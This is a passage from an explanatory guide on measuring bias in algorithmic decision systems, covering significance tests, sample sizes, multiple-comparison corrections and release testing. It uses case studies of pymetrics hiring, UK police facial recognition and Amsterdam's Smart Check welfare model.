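*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that the result also depends on the probability cut-off an analyst uses to assign people to groups. It proposes using the probabilities as weights instead, so the person in the surname example would count as 0.8 of a person in the Black selection rate and 0.2 in the White one. LinkedIn uses this approach, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off but cannot recover information that names and addresses lack. If each of 100 applicants has a 50% probability of being Black and an employer selects 50 of them, all 50 could be Black, or none could be. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that inferred group membership alone generally cannot determine the size of a gap, and recommends calculating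 the range of possible values.

The privacy objection is strongest here, because the organisation creates sensitive information about people without asking them. In the ICO's audits, suppliers had often not told candidates they were doing this. The ICO treats inferred ethnicity as sensitive data even though it is a guess, and considers it too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively. LinkedIn answers part of the objection by never assigning a member to a single race and by deleting the individual probabilities after each measurement. The section on audits and legal duties covers whether the law permits any of these methods.

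Inferred data can justify a closer look, but a small gap between groups in that data is poor evidence that a system is fair. An organisation that has to rely on inference should at least survey a random sample of people, encourage them to reply, and compare the results with the inferred data.

### The two-proportion test and its interval

Even with perfect group data, two groups that a system treats alike will seldom have exactly the same rates in a sample. The two-proportion test compares the observed difference with the variation that chance would produce:

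z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the rate for both groups together. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of samples. Analysts call a difference significant at the 5% level when z falls outside this range.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true differences that fit the data:

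(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The table applies both formulas to measured rates of 50% and 40%.

| People per group | z | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.42 | −3.7 to 23.7 |
| 250 | 2.25 | 1.3 to 18.7 |
| 400 | 2.84 | 3.1 to 16.9 |

The interval is more useful than the test when a requirement allows some difference. Suppose the limit is 3 points. With 250 people per group, the gap is significant, but the true value could still be within the limit. With 400, the whole interval lies above 3 points, so the system has broken the limit. A system passes convincingly only when the whole interval lies within the limit, and the result is undecided when the interval includes the limit.

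A common shortcut is to calculate a confidence interval for each group's rate and check whether the intervals overlap. LinkedIn reports a significant disparity only if they don't. This rule is too lenient because it misses some significant differences. With 250 people per group and rates of 50% and 40%, the difference is significant, but the intervals (43.8% to 56.2% and 33.9% to 46.1%) overlap.

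The formulas also assume that the tester knows how many people are in each group. The welfare office estimates its number of correct applications from random checks, so the formulas understate the uncertainty in its false positive rates. The office can instead use the bootstrap, in which a program draws many random samples from the office's data, with replacement, and recalculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

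### How many people a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 50% and 40%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385.

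| True rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | about 385 |
| 20% and 15% | about 900 |
| 10% and 7% | about 1,350 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a difference in a rare outcome therefore takes many people, even when the outcome is 25% more common in one group, as in the last row.

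The welfare office receives about 1,200 correct applications from each sex in a quarter. If the true false positive rates were 10% and 7%, a test on one quarter's figures would detect the difference at most about 75% of the time, and the office's use of estimated totals lowers that chance. Showing that a gap exceeds the 3-point limit is harder. If the true rates were 12% and 6%, the gap would be 6 points, but only the 3 points above the limit would count, and the office would need about 1,400 correct applications per group.

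Groups of unequal size need a different calculation. When a minority makes up 5% of the cases, the majority's rate is nearly certain, and the number of minority cases determines the test's power. Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% then takes about 200 minority cases. The office in the earlier example collected 12 minority outcomes a month, so it would need about 17 months to reach that number.

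### Correcting for many comparisons

If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it raises the number of people needed to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40% from about 385 to about 730 per group.

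The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences at or below 5%. The tester sorts the comparisons from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The limit for each p-value is 5% times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons. The tester finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that comparison and all those before it. The table shows this for ten comparisons.

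| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, five differences would be significant. Bonferroni keeps two of them and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three.

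Bonferroni suits a short list of comparisons that decide whether a system passes, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a wide search where someone will investigate each finding. A search also needs fresh data for its final test, because the most unusual group in any data set will look unusual partly by chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore formed their clusters on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. Repeating a test every month creates a similar problem, which the section on long-term operation covers.

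### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study of a hiring system in live use, shows how much these choices matter. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could require the removal of confidential company information but could not veto the findings.

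Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score at least 0.5, and the others are unlikely to get further consideration. The models do not use names or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before release.

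Across all positions, the system recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black–White impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the 5.8-point difference is far too large to be chance across this many applications. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same favourable conclusion from combined figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and z was at least 1.96. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

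| Group | Positions analysed | With adverse impact | After Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |

The correction removes most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but leaves more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants. The positions that remained after correction received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as a share of applicants, but the paper gives it as a share of applications.) If the system had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, it would have recommended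 about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and about 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

The corrected figures are the better estimate of how widespread the problem is. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, the uncorrected result may matter as much to someone investigating a single employer, because a regulator may examine one position without testing the other 771.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. The researchers expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected applicants whose race was unknown, and could not test positions where too few applicants reported their race. This is convincing for the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race differed from the rest.

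The study also does not explain the gaps. In an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and a person near the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has always been financially secure. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether a less unequal model would have worked as well. They also did not know whom the employers hired.

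### Which level to test

Combined figures can hide a failure because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In this invented example, each position has 500 White and 500 Black applicants.

| | White selected | Black selected | Black–White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 250 (50%) | 300 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Second position | 300 (60%) | 210 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Both positions | 550 (55%) | 510 (51%) | 0.93 |

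Overall, the system passes the four-fifths rule and the difference in selection rates is not significant (z = 1.79), but for the second position it clearly fails (z = 5.69). Selecting extra Black applicants for the first job does not help those rejected for the second.

Combining figures across jobs can also show a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job selects 60% of all applicants and another selects 20%, regardless of race. If 800 of 1,000 White applicants choose the first job and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the second, the overall selection rates are 52% for White applicants and 28% for Black applicants. The selection model has treated both groups alike, but the employer should still ask why the groups apply for different jobs, particularly if its own advertising steers them.

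The main test should therefore compare groups among people who compete for the same result under the same rule. In hiring, this usually means testing each position separately, which Bommasani and colleagues argue US guidelines already require. However, an example in the guidance on New York City's law on automated hiring tools appears to merge data from different positions and employers. An employer buying a tool should ask for results by position, since a favourable combined audit is weak evidence about the job it wants to fill. The welfare office applies one model and one threshold to everyone, so it should start by testing the whole caseload. If local branches set their own thresholds, it should test each branch.

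Some harms, such as an applicant being rejected for every position, appear only when results are combined across positions. Tests of single positions cannot reveal this pattern because each test includes an applicant only once. Of the applicants who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the rate of rejection by every company applied to was about what independent decisions would produce.

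### When a group is too small to test

A non-significant result for a small group does not show that the system treats it fairly. With 30 people in each group, a test has about a 12% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 50% and 40%, and the measured gap has to reach about 25 points to be significant. The minimum of 30 in the pymetrics study excludes the least reliable comparisons but does not ensure that the rest have enough power. Some of the positions where the study found no adverse impact probably had too few people to detect it.

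The tester should report the interval and call the result undecided. The usual formula fails for very small numbers, so an exact method is necessary. If the system wrongly flagged none of ten correct applications from a group, the formula would give an interval of zero width around 0%. An exact calculation shows the true rate could be as high as 26%.

Combining several small comparisons can sometimes reveal a significant gap that none of them shows alone. Suppose each of 20 positions has 50 applicants per group, with selection rates of 50% for one group and 40% for the other. The gap in any single position is not significant (z = 1.0), but the average of the 20 gaps is (z = 4.5). Because this method compares people only within their own position, differences in which positions each group applies for cannot distort the result. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the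 tester should report the individual results as well.

The tester can also merge groups, but this loses detail. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members for one test because it did not have enough data to compare all its categories. Such a test could miss a harm that affected only Native American members. If merging would hide the harm the owner is worried about, specialists can instead review every case from the small group, or the tester can run invented files that differ only in the relevant characteristic. Both methods can find specific faults, but neither measures the gap among real applicants.

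The owner should decide before the test what to do if the result is inconclusive. The welfare office could commit to extending its random checks for a fixed period and to having a second caseworker review flags on the affected group until the interval is narrow enough to draw a conclusion. Otherwise, groups with little data would be less protected, because their results are more likely to be inconclusive.

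## Testing before and at release (deployment phase)

The welfare office has settled its metrics, limits and sample sizes, so it can now test whether the system is ready for real applicants. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, the part of the Australian standard that covers testing, calls testing formal when the system has a fixed version and the results decide whether it goes into use. Each step in the table can reveal a fault that the steps above it miss.

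| Step | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the version | Someone changes the system between the test and the release |
| 2. Test on recent cases from the place of use | The system makes more errors on the office's applicants than on the supplier's test cases |
| 3. Set the threshold | No setting meets every limit |
| 4. Run paired tests | The system uses a group attribute directly, although the group totals look equal |
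| 5. Test the installed system with its users | Default settings or staff create a gap |
| 6. Do a shadow run | Incoming cases differ from stored ones |
| 7. Release to a small share of cases | Staff or applicants behave differently once decisions are real |

Before testing begins, the owner writes the acceptance criteria, meaning the results that would permit or block release. The owner applies them before step 7 and again before full release. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the British public-sector framework, also has teams document target values during project planning.

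### Version, data and threshold

A version includes the model, the threshold, the code that prepares the data and the rule for blank fields, and changing any of these can change who gets flagged. The British framework's sample release checklist includes archiving the model with its hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The office can compare hashes on the day of release to confirm that it is installing the model it tested.

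The supplier of a bought-in system may update the model without telling the buyer, so the contract should require notice and let the office keep the tested version. *Evaluate* also advises agencies to have the supplier confirm whether the system keeps learning during use. If it does, the office could ask the supplier to switch learning off until there is a baseline.

The office should test the system on its own applications from the latest months with known outcomes. If a check takes two months, even the newest of these cases are two months old. None of them may come from the training data. Specialists should also check a random sample of applications, because caseworkers previously examined only those they found suspicious.

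The office then divides these cases into two parts, chooses the threshold on one part and confirms it on the other. Suppose that at a threshold of 40% the system wrongly flags 14% of women with correct applications, which breaks the office's 10% ceiling. At 60% it finds only 66% of errors, below the required 75%. At 50% it wrongly flags 9% of women and 7% of men and finds 78% of errors, so it meets both requirements. The office should record all three results, who chose the threshold and how many caseworkers it assumed would be available, so that it can check later whether the reasons for choosing 50% still hold.

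### Paired tests

A paired test runs the same file twice, changing only a group attribute, such as the sex field and the first name. It is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester alters something that should not affect the output and checks whether the output changes. The British framework gives the example of a medical image whose classification should not change radically when its brightness shifts by 5%.

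Suppose the office makes a female and a male copy of 500 applications. The system flags 30 applications only in the female copy and 10 only in the male copy, and treats the other 460 pairs alike. Being recorded as a woman therefore raises the flag rate by 20 in 500, or 4 percentage points. If the attribute had no average effect, the 40 mismatches should split about evenly, so the test statistic is:

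z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.2

This is well outside the range expected by chance. If the system always gives the same output for the same file, each of the 40 mismatches shows that it uses the attribute, regardless of how they split. If its outputs vary, the office should also run identical copies of each file to see how often their outputs differ.

Paired tests need no outcome data, and a tester can make 500 altered files for a minority group that sends only a dozen applications a month. The tests still miss proxies (see the section on metrics). They can also produce implausible applicants, such as a man with a record of maternity leave. The tester should leave those files out or report their results separately.

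### The system as its users will have it

Suppliers may test a model without the buyer's forms, databases and staff. *Evaluate* notes that agencies may have to install a purchased system and connect it to their own environment before formal testing can start. The Australian standard also requires acceptance tests with diverse users in their working context. It recommends, but does not require, a test environment that matches the live one.

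Suppose the office's installation treats a blank postcode as a sign of high risk, and people in temporary housing often leave the postcode blank. The supplier's test data had no blanks, so the fault exists only in the installed system. The application form can also disadvantage people before the model calculates a score. The British framework warns that systems may depend on fluent reading and writing, which excludes some people with dyslexia or learning disabilities.

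To test the caseworkers, the office can give them past applications with known outcomes, showing the system's flags and assigning male and female names at random. Because the names are random, a difference in override rates between male and female names must come from the caseworkers or from chance. But the staff will know it is a test and may take more care than usual. The British framework adds checks that staff can override the system, that someone can shut it down, and that the owner can measure how often staff override it and how long a shutdown takes.

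### The shadow run and the limited release

A shadow run tests the system on applications as they arrive, while keeping its scores hidden from caseworkers. The system might flag 22% of stored applications but 31% of new ones, possibly because caseworkers had phoned applicants and corrected the stored files, while the new files still have gaps. If people who struggle with the language leave more gaps, they will receive most of the extra flags.

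The office can then use the system for a random tenth of applications and process the rest as before, as a comparison group. Random selection matters because a single branch or a group of keen volunteers may handle unusual cases, or may follow the instructions better than most staff would.

A limited release can find gross faults but is poor at measuring gaps between groups. If the office receives 1,000 applications a month, the random tenth includes about 50 from women. A fault that affects one woman in 20 has a 92% chance of occurring at least once among them. If 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, the tenth includes only about five. A fault that affects one in 20 of that minority then has a 23% chance of occurring at least once. Running this stage for longer is better than putting a larger share of the minority through an unproven system.

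The Australian standard requires phased roll-out but only recommends having a way to return to the previous version. An office that releases in stages but cannot undo a release would have to keep using the system even after finding a fault, so it should treat both as necessary.

### A result that neither passes nor fails

In a test before release, an employer's hiring tool selects 180 of 400 applicants in one group (45%) and 40 of 100 in another (40%). The impact ratio is 0.89, above the employer's minimum of 0.8, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.16. The true ratio could therefore be far below the minimum, or it could be above 1, which would mean the tool selects the smaller group at a higher rate.

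Whether the tool passes depends on how the employer wrote the criterion. It fails if the whole interval must be above 0.8, but passes if release is blocked only when the whole interval is below 0.8. An employer that chooses between these rules after seeing the result can justify either releasing the tool or blocking it.

One example of a passed fairness test in the British framework reads "no significant disparity >3%". Wording like this makes the test easier to pass with a smaller sample, because fewer differences will be significant. The stricter rule gives the owner a reason to collect enough data, though it also delays some fair systems.

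The employer has four options:

- It can collect more cases. If both selection rates stay the same, the interval clears 0.8 with about 2,500 applicants in the larger group and 625 in the smaller one. Even if the true ratio is 0.89, a sample of that size would succeed only about half the time, and an 80% chance takes roughly twice as many applicants.
- It can release the tool to a limited share of applicants, with recruiters reviewing every rejection in both groups. If the true ratio is 0.68, the tool alone would select about 140 fewer people per 1,000 applicants from the smaller group than at the larger group's rate.
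- It can change the tool and repeat the tests on fresh cases. This makes sense if paired tests or a review of the files suggest a cause.
- It can refuse release and keep its present process. Before choosing this, it should measure that process too, because recruiters with an impact ratio of 0.7 may be worse than the tool.

A longer shadow run is probably the best choice for this employer. Selection rates can be calculated without outcome data, so every new application adds to the sample without affecting anyone. A small employer may never receive 3,000 applications for one job. If so, it has to choose between refusing release and a limited release that it can stop quickly.

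Under the British framework, the team recommends that the owner proceed, proceed with conditions or rework the system. Technical staff and legal or policy staff both review the fairness results, and someone signs off any remaining disparity and gives reasons. The sign-off should include an expiry date. Otherwise, a condition meant for one month of limited release may still be in place years later.

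Whatever the decision, the office stores a baseline made up of the tested version, its settings, the results and, where the law allows, the test files. It should keep the counts for each group as well as the ratios. If the impact ratio later falls from 0.89 to 0.80, an analyst needs to know that the first figure came from 500 people to tell whether the change exceeds chance.

### Facial recognition in British policing

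British police use facial recognition to compare pictures from CCTV, phones and doorbells with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests. The Home Office upgraded the system in 2021 but commissioned the tests only in winter 2023. Ministers published the results in December 2025, but a system's owner needs such results before release.

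*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of Cognitec's facial recognition algorithm by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not, so any match in the second group was false. The face-match threshold sets how similar two faces must be before the system returns a picture.

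| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

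At 0.8, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the figure for all Black people understates how badly the system worked for Black women. With 60 Black women in the test, the 95% interval for their 9.9% rate is roughly 5% to 15%, still far above the 0.1% for White women.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false matches, but searches then miss 13.1% of the Black people in the database, compared with 8.7% of the White people and 2.1% of the Asian people. A missed match mostly harms the investigation, while a false match can make someone a suspect because their old custody picture resembles the person police are looking for.

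The National Physical Laboratory also recalculated who would appear as the top false match if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people under arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up about 1% of the searches but 9% of the false top matches, and Asian men made up 7% of the searches but 27% of the false top matches. The test database contained equal numbers from each group, which probably made the minorities' share of false matches higher than it would be with the real database.

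### The dispute over the threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

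At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. It does not show how many real leads the forces lost, because possible matches include false ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct matches by 7 percentage points. The loss in practice may be larger, since blurred pictures tend to lower the scores of true matches. To settle the dispute, the police could rerun old searches in which they later confirmed the person's identity, and count the correct and false matches at both thresholds for each group.

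The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the official summary, searches at the operational setting find the right person over 99% of the time when that person is in the database. The laboratory figure at 0.85 was 97.4%, so the setting is probably around 0.8 or lower, where at least 5.5% of searches for Black people outside the database return a false match. That rate is hard to reconcile with the summary's statement that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

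By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, but the data protection regulator, the ICO, heard of it only in November 2025, as it complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

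To contain the problem, the Home Office relies on trained operators and investigating officers to check every match, and the police reissued their training and guidance after the tests. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of the inspection, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches.

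Regulators had also been looking at other forces and systems. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, a separate technology that scans faces in public places, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO's audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* (2026). In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government announced plans for a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. If that body can require tests before release, it could prevent another delay of years between an upgrade and the published results.

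### How release tests go wrong

Reused test data can make a system look better than it is. The Metropolitan Police collected the volunteers' photographs in 2022 to test another company's algorithm. Reusing them lets the laboratory compare products on equal terms, but most of them are sharp and show the whole face. The inspectors found that police were uploading images that were blurred or contained several faces. The laboratory warns that poorer pictures may require a different threshold, so its results are stronger evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is in daily use.

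A subtler problem is tuning to the test, where developers try versions of a model until one passes. Suppose a model's actual false positive rates are 10% for women and 6% for men, a gap that exceeds the welfare office's 3-point limit. In a test on 650 correct applications from each sex, the model still has about a 25% chance of showing a gap below 3 points. If the developers try five equally biased versions, each on a separate sample of this size, the chance that at least one appears to pass is about 77%. The remedy is to test only the final version, once, on a set of cases the developers have never seen.

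Idemia's algorithm, which replaced Cognitec's, shows how a threshold can fit the test too closely. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale gave perfect results for every group. But the laboratory found that range from the scores of the same photographs, where the highest false match scored 3051 and the lowest correct match scored 3981. The live database has about a hundred times as many pictures, so there are many more chances of a close resemblance.

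The perfect result is encouraging, since no threshold achieved it for Cognitec on the same pictures. But the test included only 60 Black women, so zero false matches among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Gaps also reappear outside the range of thresholds that gave the perfect result. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of these tests, the operational settings will be based on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and officials will monitor the service in use. A separate set of real police images would be the best check on the chosen threshold.

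Finally, a test may leave out important parts of how a system is used. Both laboratory reports exclude the operators' review of the matches, the safeguard the Home Office relies on most. The software version also matters. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the police database ran version 5.5 while Cognitec was selling 5.9, and that the company credits its later versions with much less bias. Those versions may be much less biased, but that doesn't help people whose pictures go through version 5.5, and a buyer would have to test 5.9 before relying on the company's claim.

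## Testing in the first months of live use (stabilisation phase)

Once a system goes live, its owner has to check whether the release test results still hold. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The model passed its bias tests after some repairs but failed within months of going live.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the case because the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. The journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

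### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Amsterdam mainly wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

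Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. It labelled every application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating. An enforcement officer then decided whether the label was right, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register.

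### Four measures of the original model

Lighthouse Reports published error figures for the original model by nationality. The table converts them into rounded counts per 1,000 applicants.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

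These counts give four quite different pictures of the same model.

| Metric | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch relative to Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged, of all applicants) | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, of those flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, of all applicants) | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |

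The model looks slightly biased against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The other three metrics suggest bias in the opposite direction.

The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that this burden should fall equally on every group. It rejected the false discovery rate because, in its view, that rate measures the model's efficiency and ignores the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

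The false positive share is also practical in live use because it requires outcomes only for flagged applicants. But it understates the risk to an honest non-Dutch applicant. In these data, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications were worth investigating, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

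### The trial and the repaired model

The city next ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

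The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before a release. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To repair the model, the city reweighted the training data so that problem applications from non-Western nationals counted for less and their sound applications counted for more. The gap in false positive shares by nationality almost disappeared. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that this method can narrow gaps partly by making a model miss more cases in one group, while overall accuracy barely changes.

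Other gaps remained or grew. The city did not try to correct the bias against men. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, and so did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The city told Pulitzer Center that it had not included whether applicants had children in its own bias analysis.

In internal tests, the repaired model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city said in its register entry that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

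The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project in March 2022, even though it had convinced the city to drop age and several other variables. It considered the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against women with a migration background. The group totals that the city gave Lighthouse Reports cannot be used to check this, because they cover each characteristic separately.

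### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register places it between April and July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now had consequences.

The gap by nationality reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also missed both main objectives, as investigations rose and the chance that an investigation was justified hardly differed from the caseworkers' record.

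Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Stopping the pilot was still reasonable, because a system that leads to more investigations without finding problems more often has failed even if it treats every group alike.

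### Why the gap reversed

Investigations probably rose because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among live applications. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. Suppose half the training cases and 7% of live applications are worth investigating, and the model scores each kind of case as it did in training. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of about 1:10 instead of 56:44, or a real risk of roughly 9%. An application would need a score of about 0.94 to have a real risk of 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

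The reversed gap is harder to explain. Reweighting alone cannot account for it, because the reweighted model had come close to equality before the pilot. There are at least four other possible causes.

| Explanation | How it could reverse the gap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Dutch applicants and women have more scores just above 0.56 | Recalculate the gaps at higher thresholds |
| Subjective labels | Staff judge the same kind of file differently in the trial and the pilot | Have specialists re-examine files from both, without seeing group or earlier verdict |
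| Small sample | The pilot happened to include more wrong flags on some groups | Calculate intervals from the group counts |
| Changed population | The pilot's applicants differ from those of 2021–22 | Recalculate the pilot's results with the trial's mix of applicants |

The city can test a higher threshold, such as 0.7 or 0.9, using results it already has, because staff assessed every application above 0.56. It could not test a lower threshold this way, because applications below 0.56 went through without the same check.

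The label problem also affects the measurement. The city admitted that deciding which applications were worth investigating involved subjective judgement. Nothing happened to applicants in the trial, but in the pilot a confirmed flag led to a full investigation. If that made officers more willing to dismiss flags on Dutch applicants, the Dutch false positive share would have risen without any change in the model.

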